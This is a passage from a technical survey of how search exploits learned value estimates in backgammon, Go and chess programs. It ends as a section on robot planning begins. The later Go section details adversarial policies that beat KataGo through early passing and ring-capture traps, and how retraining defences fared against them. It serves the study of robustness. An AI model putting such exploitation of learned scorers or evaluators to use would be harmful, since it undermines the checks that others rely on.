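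Version 2.0 introduced a 2-ply search. For each promising move, the program found the opponent's best reply for each of the 21 possible rolls and averaged the resulting values, weighting each by the roll's probability. Expected points can be averaged this way, unlike the log-odds of an expert's preference.

Version 2.0 had also trained on many more games than version 1.0, so the search's contribution can't be determined from its results. Tesauro had expected a small to moderate gain from 2-ply search. Version 3.0 had the same network size and number of training games as version 2.1 but looked one step further ahead, and it gained an estimated 0.07 to 0.08 points per game. More search seems to have helped, although even three steps is shallow compared with searches in chess.

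### Large errors that cancel

TD-Gammon played strongly even though its estimates seemed too inaccurate for such play. Tesauro reports that its estimates of expected points were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. In the 1992 experiments, the estimated chances of winning were typically off by about 10%, while good and bad moves usually differed by 1% or less.

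A network can choose the best move with inaccurate estimates of the winning chances, as long as it ranks that move first. In an example from Tesauro, moves A and B have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. One network estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843, so it selects B even though both estimates are within 0.004 of the true values. Another network's estimates of 0.719 and 0.621 are both too low by more than 0.12, but they lead it to select A, the better move.

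Tesauro explains TD-Gammon's success by the similarity of the positions it compares. All of them arise from small changes to the same board, so the network tends to make nearly the same error on each, and the errors cancel when it compares two moves. If each error has standard deviation s and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the difference between two estimates has standard deviation

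s · √(2(1 − ρ)).

Suppose the error in each move's estimated value is normally distributed with a standard deviation s of 0.1 points, and one move is better than another by 0.01 points. If the errors are independent, the better move gets the higher estimate only 53% of the time. That rises to 76% when the correlation between the errors is 0.99 and to 99% when it is 0.999. Such fine distinctions are reliable only if the correlation is extremely high, and Tesauro inferred that it was high from how well the program played.

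The cancellation also weakens the winner's curse. With a correlation of 0.99, the part of the error that differs between moves has a standard deviation of 0.01 points, a tenth of the total. If ten moves are equally good, the top estimate is therefore too high by about 0.015 points instead of 0.15. Less of the error should cancel when the candidates differ more, for example when one move hits an opposing piece and another doesn't.

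Comparison training targets these differences directly, whereas a value network learns them only as a by-product of predicting results. Its predictions can improve while its choice of moves gets worse. In the simple endgames, Tesauro found that the average error in the estimated winning chances kept falling during training, while the share of correct moves usually peaked after tens of thousands of games and then declined. He suggested that the test positions might have differed from those in training, or that the training was reducing prediction errors that didn't matter for choosing moves.

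### Doubling the stakes

Errors don't cancel when a player has to decide whether to accept a double. In backgammon, a player can offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must either accept or forfeit the current stake. Suppose the stake is one point, the opponent has a chance p of winning and a chance g of losing a gammon, and no one doubles again. Accepting is worth

2p − 2(1 − p − g) − 4g = 4p − 2 − 2g

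points on average, and declining is worth −1. The opponent should therefore accept if p is at least 0.25 + g/2. Because the value of declining is known exactly, an error in the estimated value of accepting has nothing to cancel against.

TD-Gammon did not learn when to double during training. Tesauro later added a formula from the 1970s that used the network's estimates to make doubling decisions. According to *the neural net backgammon programs*, a web page last updated in 2001, biases in these estimates had little effect on the choice of moves but could harm doubling decisions. Kit Woolsey, a leading player who studied the program, confirmed that it accepted too many doubles in some types of position because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon. For example, with a 32% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing a gammon, accepting is worth −1.12 points, so the program should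 decline and lose only 1 point. If it estimates the gammon risk at 10%, it calculates −0.92 and accepts.

A value network's estimates can therefore be on the right kind of scale and still be badly calibrated where it matters. But they are estimates of quantities that the formula needs, unlike scores trained only on choices between moves, and more training or better inputs can improve them.

### What changed along with the loss

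Networks trained on expert choices and networks trained on game results differed in several ways, most obviously in the source of their labels. Experts can share mistakes, and a network trained on their choices learns them. For about 30 years, nearly all experts played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point. When TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times, splitting the two rearmost pieces gave better results. Some players tried splitting successfully in tournaments, and Tesauro reports that slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

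The comparison networks also learned from fewer positions, about 15,000, while 200,000 games of self-play produce more than ten million. Positions from the same game share one result, so the gap in information is smaller than the gap in positions. Tesauro estimates that a game provides one bit of information, or two with gammons, so 200,000 games provide 200,000 to 400,000 bits. One choice among 20 moves provides at most 4.3 bits, so 15,000 choices provide no more than about 65,000.

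The two kinds of network also learned from different positions. By copying the expert, the comparison networks often reached complicated blocking positions that they could not evaluate well. The self-play network raced and attacked more, and it trained on the positions this style led to. The dice helped by forcing it into varied positions. Tesauro notes that in games without chance, self-play can stay within a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works only there.

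Self-play also provided new labels as the network changed, but people can provide them too. Tesauro and Sejnowski had added about 800 positions that their network had misplayed and about 150 designed to correct particular mistakes. In one position, the network scored a quiet move at 0.98 and the correct move, a hit, at 0.95. Adding a strongly negative score for the quiet move didn't fix the error, because many other examples in the data rewarded similar moves, so they had to construct about 20 positions of the same type.

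None of these experiments changed only the source of the labels. One way to do so would be to play out both positions in each expert-labeled pair many times, relabel the one that wins more often as better, and train on the new comparisons with the same loss.

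## Go and chess: search guided by predicted win probability

TD-Gammon searched at most three steps ahead. Go and chess programs evaluate hundreds or thousands of positions before each move, so they have far more chances to find a position that the network overrates. They still play far better with search than without it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets a few extra points, called *komi*, because Black moves first. Silver and colleagues estimate about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess.

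### AlphaGo's value network

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's value network to predict game results, coded as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, by minimizing squared error.

The first attempt to train the value network used complete games between strong human players on an internet server. It failed because the network *overfitted*, memorizing its training data instead of learning rules that apply to new positions. The server's games provided about 29 million positions but only 160,000 results. Consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share a result, so the network could reduce its training error by matching a position to its game and outputting that game's result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on unseen data.

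The solution was to generate 30 million self-play games and take one position from each. The program picked a random move number, played up to that point with a policy that imitated human experts, and made one random legal move. A stronger policy then finished the game. Only the position after the random move and the game's result went into the training data. After training on this data, the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on unseen ones. The fall from 0.37 to 0.234 on unseen positions isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the two experiments took those positions from different kinds of games. The gap between training and unseen error, which shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, is better evidence of the improvement.

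The random move probably helped the search too, because a search tree contains many positions that follow a bad move, and games between strong players include few such positions.

AlphaGo evaluated each leaf in its search by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, in which a fast, weak policy played the game to its end. With the same policy network guiding the search, its Elo rating was 2,177 using the value network alone, 2,416 using rollouts alone and 2,890 using both. (A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.) The value network estimated the results of good play, while the rollouts gave actual results of poor play, and their errors were apparently different enough to partly cancel.

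### Training on the search's own games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped both the human games and the rollouts. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned through a loop that AlphaZero later applied to chess and shogi. A single network outputs a policy p and a value v, and training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays against itself, making 1,600 passes of MCTS before each move. It picks moves in proportion to their visits for the first 30 moves of a game and plays the most-visited move after that.
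2. The rules determine the winner, z. The program stores each position of the game with z and with π, the search's move probabilities, which it calculates from the visits.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖². The first term fits the value to the result, the second fits the policy to the search's choices, and the third penalizes large weights.
4. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, it takes over the generation of games.

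AlphaGo Zero trained on more than one position per game. In a three-day run, it played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 290 samples per game. It drew these positions from the latest 500,000 games, so older results dropped out of the data. Combining policy and value in one network also reduced the value error, which the paper attributes mainly to the two tasks regularizing each other.

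The training data contain the positions that the program reached in its games, not the leaves it evaluated and rejected during the search. This affects which errors training corrects. Each side's search favours positions that the network overrates for that side. When Black plays into such a position, training on the games that Black then loses corrects the error. A position that the network underrates for Black is overrated for White, so White may steer the game there even though Black avoids it. To add variety, the program also mixes random noise into the policy's move probabilities for the current position, giving the noise a weight of one quarter.

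After a longer training run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move its policy gave the highest probability. With search, it reached 5,185.

### What limits the exploitation of value errors

MCTS rates a move by the average value of all the leaves it has evaluated below that move, which is one reason a search this large doesn't simply find the network's worst mistakes. If one leaf among 1,000 is overrated by 50 percentage points, the average rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Best-of-1,000 would return that leaf if it had the top score.

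Averaging works less well on errors that the leaves share. If n leaves have errors with standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If s is 10 percentage points and there are 1,000 leaves, this is 0.3 points when the errors are independent and 5 points when their correlation is 0.25. Adding more leaves would hardly reduce the second figure. Shared errors helped TD-Gammon because they cancelled when it compared two moves. In Go they cancel only if they affect both moves equally. If the network misjudges a fight that only one of the moves starts, the error stays in that move's average. *Analyzing Simulations* (2013), a study of rollouts in Go, sets out the related hypothesis that avoiding systematic bias matters much more than keeping errors small. It also found that the number of blunders a rollout policy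 made did not predict how well a search using that policy played.

Choosing the most-visited move is another safeguard. Silver and colleagues describe it as less sensitive to outliers than choosing the move with the highest average value.

But averages also respond slowly to new results, good or bad. A post in the forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates* describes a search that rates move A at 70% and move B at 65% after a few thousand visits, then finds a reply that shows A's true value is 30%. If A has 2,000 visits, its average falls below B's only after another 286 visits at 30%. B must then also overtake A in visits before the program will choose it, so a program that runs out of time may play A even after finding the refutation.

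The policy also limits which errors the search can find. In AlphaGo Zero, each pass picks the move with the highest value of

average value + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, an untried move starts with a value of 0, and the best move so far has a probability of 50% and an average of 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1. The search tries a move with P = 10% within about 20 visits, but a move with P = 0.1% has to wait for about 90,000. Strange moves, which lead to positions unlike the training data, therefore get little attention.

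This protection can also keep the search away from good moves that the policy overlooks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined chess puzzles that a network's policy gets wrong. The value output was also too low on these puzzles, giving the side to move an average win probability of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% on puzzles the policy solved. When the value estimate shares the policy's error, it does not direct the search toward the overlooked move.

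Deeper search can replace the network's estimates with actual results, because the program uses the rules to score any branch that reaches the end of the game. This helps most in endgames, although it doesn't eliminate errors there. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) matched KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, against a solver that plays perfectly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches.

Retraining corrects errors that survive the search if the program's own games reach the relevant positions. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* identifies two weaknesses of this process: self-play explores too few of the positions the network is most uncertain about, and the result of a single game is a noisy label. KataGo's developers have sometimes supplied the missing positions themselves. The Jane Street blog post *Updates and a New Run* describes training KataGo for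 a famously difficult Go problem. Most of the training games started from the problem or from positions in attempted solutions, because Go programs were known to handle large fights and unusual shapes poorly. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a network for 9 × 9 boards whose extra training included large trees of positions that the main networks had seriously misjudged.

Only some of this protection comes from training on outcomes:

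| Safeguard | What the outcome target contributes | What the setting contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over leaves | A score whose average is meaningful | Many continuations of each move |
| Policy probabilities | Nothing | A policy that predicts good moves |
| Real results in the tree | Estimates in the same unit as results | Rules that decide every finished game |
| Retraining | A label from every finished game | New games for the cost of computation, and an opponent that punishes mistakes |

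A preference-trained score could use the same policy probabilities, and people could correct it with new comparisons, though this would take more work than using the rules of Go and chess to determine who won.

### Large trees and finite budgets

In online debates about AlphaZero, some argue that the value network's errors stop mattering in a large enough tree, because more branches reach finished games and real results gradually outweigh the estimates. On this view, the network just stores approximate answers so that the search doesn't have to compute everything again. Silver and colleagues note that MCTS converges to optimal play in the limit.

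The opposing view is that a real search is nowhere near this limit, so its choice of moves depends mostly on the learned estimates. The size of Go supports this view, because 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game give about 10^360 possible sequences. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 passes are too few to cover even the 62,500 sequences of two moves, so nearly every leaf's value is an estimate except near the end of a game.

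A finite search can also favour moves that merely delay a loss. If a group of stones is doomed, a forcing move and its reply push the capture back two moves, perhaps beyond the search's depth, and the network may then overrate the position at the leaf. In the forum thread *search algorithm, horizontal communication*, KataGo's author suggests that this *horizon effect* is the main reason Go programs waste forcing moves they should save.

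The convergence argument also doesn't depend on how the network was trained. A search that reached every finished game would correct a scorer trained on human preferences, or even one that returned random numbers. The argument shows why real results inside the tree are valuable, but gives no reason to prefer outcome-trained estimates at the leaves. Their advantage has to come from being more accurate in searches small enough to run in practice.

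### Calibrated for which players?

A predicted win probability of 70% applies to games between particular players. KataGo's author explains that the value output picks up any feature of a position that correlates with winning in the training games. KataGo uses this for handicap games by giving the network the difference between the two sides' amounts of search as an input, so that it learns how much that difference changes the chance of winning.

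AlphaGo Zero shows how much the choice of players matters. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted the results of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero did, even though AlphaGo Zero soon became the much stronger player.

A calibrated number can also come from converting an existing score, rather than from training on results. Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, used to express its evaluations in pawns. Since version 15.1, released in 2022, it has scaled them so that +1 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study of human chess, converted engine scores into win probabilities for people. It rounded each score to the nearest tenth of a pawn and counted how often players won from positions with that score, using at least 100,000 observations for each plotted point and separate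 curves for players of different ratings. A conversion like this is calibrated for the games used to fit it, and a reward model needs the same kind of extra step.

To save time during training, AlphaGo Zero resigned games against itself when its predicted chance of winning fell below a threshold. It played 10% of games to the end to measure how often the side that would have resigned went on to win, and it set the threshold to keep this share below 5%. This made its decisions to resign reliable in self-play, but it didn't show whether a prediction of 60% or 80% was accurate.

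Chess networks now often predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, so that each can be compared with actual frequencies. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that does this and converts the three numbers into one expected value for the search. The project kept no record of a separate test of whether the change made the program stronger.

These measurements show that evaluations can match results closely for the players and positions used to fit them, sometimes after a conversion. But the measurements use positions that occurred in games, while a search also evaluates positions that follow moves no good player would make. Good calibration on positions from games doesn't guarantee good calibration on these other positions.

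### Corrections during the search

KataGo corrects value errors during search as well as through training. In January 2021, it added *subtree value bias correction*, which compares the network's initial estimate of a position with the average that the search finds below it. The program then applies part of the difference to other positions in the tree that follow the same local moves. This targets errors that these positions share, which averaging doesn't remove. KataGo's developers estimated a gain of 20 to 50 Elo points with several thousand search passes per move, equivalent to winning 53% to 57% of games against the uncorrected version.

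The correction works only if the positions it groups together share an error. In an October 2025 release, KataGo stopped applying the correction after a player passes, because it was mixing evaluations of positions that had too little in common. The same release added an experimental memory for blind spots, which is off by default. If a user follows a line of play until the program finds a good move it had missed, and then returns to an earlier position, the search can use that move there.

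Some errors come from averaging. The release notes in KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* describe a problem with searches that run on many processor threads. When other threads were already exploring all the good moves, the spare threads explored poor ones, whose low values entered the averages. KataGo then missed tactics or played very strange moves. Version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, mostly fixed this and also included search improvements that added about 75 Elo points with the same networks. Later versions report the network's own estimate of how uncertain its predictions are.

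Stockfish uses a form of minimax, but it also adjusts its evaluations as it searches. Version 18, released in 2026, does this with a "Correction History" based on patterns found during the search. Both programs give more weight to the result of a deeper search than to the network's first estimate. That is usually reasonable in a game, where looking further ahead brings the search closer to a real result. Best-of-N with a reward model scores each finished answer only once, so it has no later estimate to correct the first.

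### Near-certain wins look alike

A win by half a point and a win by 50 points have the same label. Once a program is almost certain to win, a move that gives away several points hardly changes its predicted win probability, and the network's errors can easily be larger than that change.

*SAI* (2019) compared Leela Zero, a volunteer-trained reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, with SAI, a related program that can aim for larger margins. Two strong amateur players judged 20 wins by each program. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's wins and 18 of SAI's. Yet Leela Zero won more games overall, so its suboptimal moves were a fault only if the margin mattered.

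If a value network is trained on the score difference instead of the win probability, averaging can favor moves that usually lose. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that a small chance of a huge win could then outweigh a likely win by half a point. Suppose one move wins by 0.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 0.5, while another wins by 60 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. Their average scores are 0.4 and 4, so a search for the highest average score picks the second move, which loses four games out of five.

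In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9 × 9 board to predict the final score difference, and compared it with a SAI network trained on wins and losses. After 1.4 million self-play games, the score-trained program was about 1,500 Elo points weaker, a gap that implies winning fewer than one game in 5,000. It also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In several even positions, it lost by attacking recklessly for a larger lead instead of taking a narrow win. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better overall result.

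Both programs learned pointwise from finished games and trained on new games from their own searches, and the score labels were exact. The main difference was what the labels measured, so a search can fail on a target that contains no human judgment. However, each target was used in only one training run, and the score target required other changes, such as playing on after the winner was clear. Pasqualini and colleagues also divided scores by 81 to fit Leela Zero's existing search code. A five-point difference therefore became 0.06, whereas a win and a loss differ by 1 on Leela Zero's usual scale from 0 to 1. If the exploration constant stayed the same, the search gave much less weight to differences between moves, which could explain part of the gap.

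KataGo and SAI use the score without making it the main target. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo's network, which predicts the final score difference as well as the winner. According to Pasqualini and colleagues, KataGo's search maximizes a weighted sum of the win rate and a nonlinear function of the score. SAI trains only on wins and losses, but its network estimates how the chance of winning would change if a player received extra points or had to give some up.

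When one side is far ahead, the predicted win probability barely changes with the score. This stops a few huge wins from dominating an average, but it also makes winning moves hard to tell apart. Subtracting a virtual penalty from the leader's score makes the differences larger. Suppose the chance of winning with a lead of x points is σ(0.4x), where σ is the logistic function. A move that reduces a 20-point lead to 17 lowers the chance from 99.97% to 99.89%. With a 15-point penalty, the same move lowers it from 88% to 69%.

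### When the policy and the value disagree

A program can play well even when its value network is wrong about many positions. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained small AlphaZero networks on tic-tac-toe, 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the researchers could compare the networks' estimates with the true value of a position under perfect play.

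In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the program learned to play perfectly with search. But when Grupen and colleagues checked every legal position, the network confidently predicted the wrong winner in about 4% of them. In some, the policy chose the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. This can happen because AlphaZero's loss function has separate terms for the policy and the value, and nothing in it requires them to agree. The value errors were largest in positions the program had rarely or never visited during training.

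To find such positions in the larger games, Grupen and colleagues forced trained programs to play the move that their search rated least likely. In 100,000 games of each type, they found 10,241 badly evaluated endgame positions in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average squared errors were 2.63 and 2.36 out of a maximum of 4, but these averages cover only positions chosen for their large errors.

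Their measure of disagreement is less convincing. It converts the values of the positions after each move into probabilities proportional to e^v, then measures how far these are from the search's move probabilities. Since v lies between −1 and 1, the resulting probabilities can't strongly favor one move. If a Connect Four position has one winning move and six losing ones, and the network values all seven correctly, the formula gives the winning move a probability of only 55%. If the search always picks that move, the measured disagreement is 0.59, although the policy and the value agree completely. The average for the badly evaluated Connect Four positions was 0.975, so part of that may come from the formula. This could also explain why a network trained from random starting positions had very accurate values but showed more disagreement than the ordinary one. The comparison with true values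 does not have this problem.

Grupen and colleagues reduced the errors without changing the source of the labels. During training, their program sometimes chose moves by value alone, and it trained on the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions that changed the network's estimate most. In the badly evaluated positions, the average error fell to 1.20 in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 1.29 in Connect Four. The original errors therefore came largely from the selection of training positions. Larger networks for Go and chess may have fewer errors of this kind, but these games also have far more positions that self-play never reaches, and an opponent can try to steer the game into them.

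## Attacks on Go programs: what outcome training leaves exploitable

KataGo learns from positions that its own games reach, but an opponent can steer a game into positions that those games don't reach. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to do this. This program loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo far stronger than the best humans.

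### How the attacker learned

During a game, the attacking program, or *adversary*, could only place stones or pass, like any player. Its one advantage was that it could run the *victim*, a frozen copy of KataGo, on any position and read the network's outputs, though it had no access to the weights. Anyone who can run a Go program on their own computer can do the same.

The adversary learned much as KataGo did, by predicting results and imitating its own search, but it played against the victim instead of itself. It trained only on positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to beat the victim rather than copy it. Its tree search took the victim's replies from the victim's policy network. This models the victim exactly if the victim plays without search, but underestimates its strength if it searches.

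A network with random weights would lose every game to KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 *visits* per move, where a visit is one pass of the tree search. Training took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

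KataGo searches continuations of the current position and picks moves with high value estimates. The adversary's training is also a search, but over ways of playing the whole game, and it reinforces whatever beats KataGo. The adversary is too weak to win by good play, so it wins by reaching positions that KataGo confidently misjudges.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while stray enemy stones still prevented KataGo's largest territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning after its final move was always above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched KataGo. When they trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, it found a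 different weakness.

### A ring of stones that looks safe

In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves that even someone who has played for a few months might find, such as capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. Its predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often just one move before.

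Wang and colleagues checked that the ring itself causes the error. They broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones, without altering the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, another reimplementation of AlphaZero. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

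People can use the attack more effectively. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games, without computer help, against the strongest program then available on an online Go server. The expert also won after giving the program nine *handicap stones* (extra stones at the start). A human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie says that people can still beat top programs by "playing dumb", even when they give the program nine stones. He was describing the known attack on a livestream, so his claim is not a new test of current programs.

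### How much more search helps

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 128 or more visits per move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. This roughly 2,400-fold increase in search raised KataGo's win rate from 3% to 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the second figure. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

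More search corrects some of the errors. Wang's team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo's top choice was a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

But those games came from an adversary that had trained against a victim using at most 256 visits. Further training against deeper search produced traps that take more moves to close. In a sample of the earlier adversary's wins against the 1,600-visit victim, it could capture the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The average was 8.4 moves for the final adversary against a victim with ten million visits. In five positions from games against a million-visit victim, KataGo still chose a losing move when given a billion visits.

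Averaging over leaves doesn't help much here, because nearly every leaf contains the same ring and so shares the error. The search has to look far enough ahead to see the capture. If each side had ten plausible moves per turn, there would be a million sequences of six moves and a hundred million of eight, so delaying the capture by two moves would mean a hundred times as many sequences to search. A real search is more selective, but that may not help, since the policy probably puts little weight on attacking a group that looks safe.

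With a realistic amount of search, KataGo corrects the errors that it can refute within a few moves. An adversary trained against it learns to exploit the errors that remain.

### Retraining on the attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. The adversary still captured rings, but in a different part of the board.

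In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table gives the results of ring attacks from both papers.

| Network under attack | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023, after 5 months of attack positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
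| December 2023, after a year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, after 17 months | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Not reported | 78% at 65,536 |

Each row has a different adversary with a different amount of training, so the rising figures from 2023 to 2024 don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The effect of retraining is clearer when the adversary stays the same. After KataGo's developer added positions from the December 2023 row's adversary to KataGo's training data, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary in the May 2024 row. Its total training, including the earlier stages it built on, used 9% as much computing power as KataGo's.

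They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, apparently to recapture one. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, even though the network's inputs mark the moves that this rule forbids. It worked less well against deeper search, and retraining reduced its win rate at 512 visits to zero.

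For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the victim's training compute and never against the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks take more compute but did not prevent them. It also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the original network won 66% of its games against the defended one when both had 4,096 visits.

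A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that retraining could fix or "a huge field of miscalibrations". The evidence so far lies somewhere in between. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring, and KataGo could learn to stop any particular one with fairly little computing power. But what it learned didn't carry over to the next variant, even though people find the variants about equally easy to defend against. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so more efficient ways of finding attacks could make this kind of training more effective.

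### Changing the network

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness might come from the type of network. Go programs have mostly used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points and may learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, and found that it had the weakness too. They estimate that the program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at twice that many visits, and even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

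*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This design reduced the success rate of a ring-attacking adversary from 70% to 24%, and the mean squared error of the network's value estimates on ring positions from 2.58 to 1.07. The estimates were still poor if values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as in AlphaZero, because a network that output 0 for every position would have an error of 1. The success rates are also for an existing adversary, and KataGo's defences against existing adversaries failed against newly trained ones.

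The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That is evidence about ordinary games, and the vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that these networks resist attacks.

### Whether the failure needs an opponent

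These experiments show that search can exploit a scorer trained on outcomes. KataGo's predictions were much more accurate in self-play than in the games it lost to the adversary, so good calibration in self-play didn't make them reliable elsewhere.

The vulnerability seems to come from the choice of training positions, not from the outcome labels. The early-passing adversary had its own value network, trained on the results of its games against KataGo. Shortly before the end of the 250 sample games, this network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the adversary won 98.8% of them. KataGo's estimates for the same games were almost completely wrong.

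Self-play may even have reinforced KataGo's error about rings. If both sides treat a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so it survives and the result matches the estimate. An estimate of 99% could then be correct for games between two copies of KataGo but badly wrong against an opponent that attacks the ring. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play contributes to the problem, because an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots gives a program little reason to explore. They suggest training against a more varied set of opponents, but didn't test this.

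Such failures also seem to be rare unless an opponent looks for them. Go players had used KataGo widely since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before they did. The simple scripted attacks they tried, such as playing random moves around the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, did not work well once KataGo had at least four visits.

Ordinary play by the strongest humans gives similar evidence. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, a report on the first game, quotes him as saying before the match that humans "simply cannot beat AI" on even terms. Wang's co-author, by contrast, used the ring attack to beat a KataGo-based program while giving it nine stones. The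 difference between the two handicaps is very large, although the results aren't directly comparable because that program had less training on attack positions, if any, than KataGo had in 2026.

An adversary can beat a program it never trained against. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer all lost games to an adversary that had trained only against KataGo. Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting its groups one at a time. When KataGo played both sides from there, Black lost 40% of the games. Neither side was trying to exploit the other, so the unfamiliar position was enough to cause the failure. Self-play from an empty board seldom leads to such positions, but a robot's planner can reach unfamiliar states without an opponent.

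## Simulated robots: planning against learned values and learned preferences

A simulated robot can move each joint by any amount within a range, so its planner samples action sequences rather than listing every move as a Go program does. It predicts where each sequence leads and scores the results. In two sets of experiments from 2026, one with value networks and one with reward models, this search often made robots perform worse than a policy acting alone.

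The simulator computes a reward at every step, for example from the robot's speed or the position of a drawer. The true objective is the *return*, the sum of these rewards over an episode. A value network predicts the remaining return, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight.

Both sets of experiments use a planner called *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). In its basic form, it repeats these steps every time the robot acts:

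1. It samples N sequences of actions, or plans, many of them close to what a policy would do.
2. It predicts the outcome of each plan with a model of how actions change the robot's state, and the scorer gives plan i a score J_i.
3. It gives plan i a weight proportional to e^(J_i/λ), where λ is the *temperature*.
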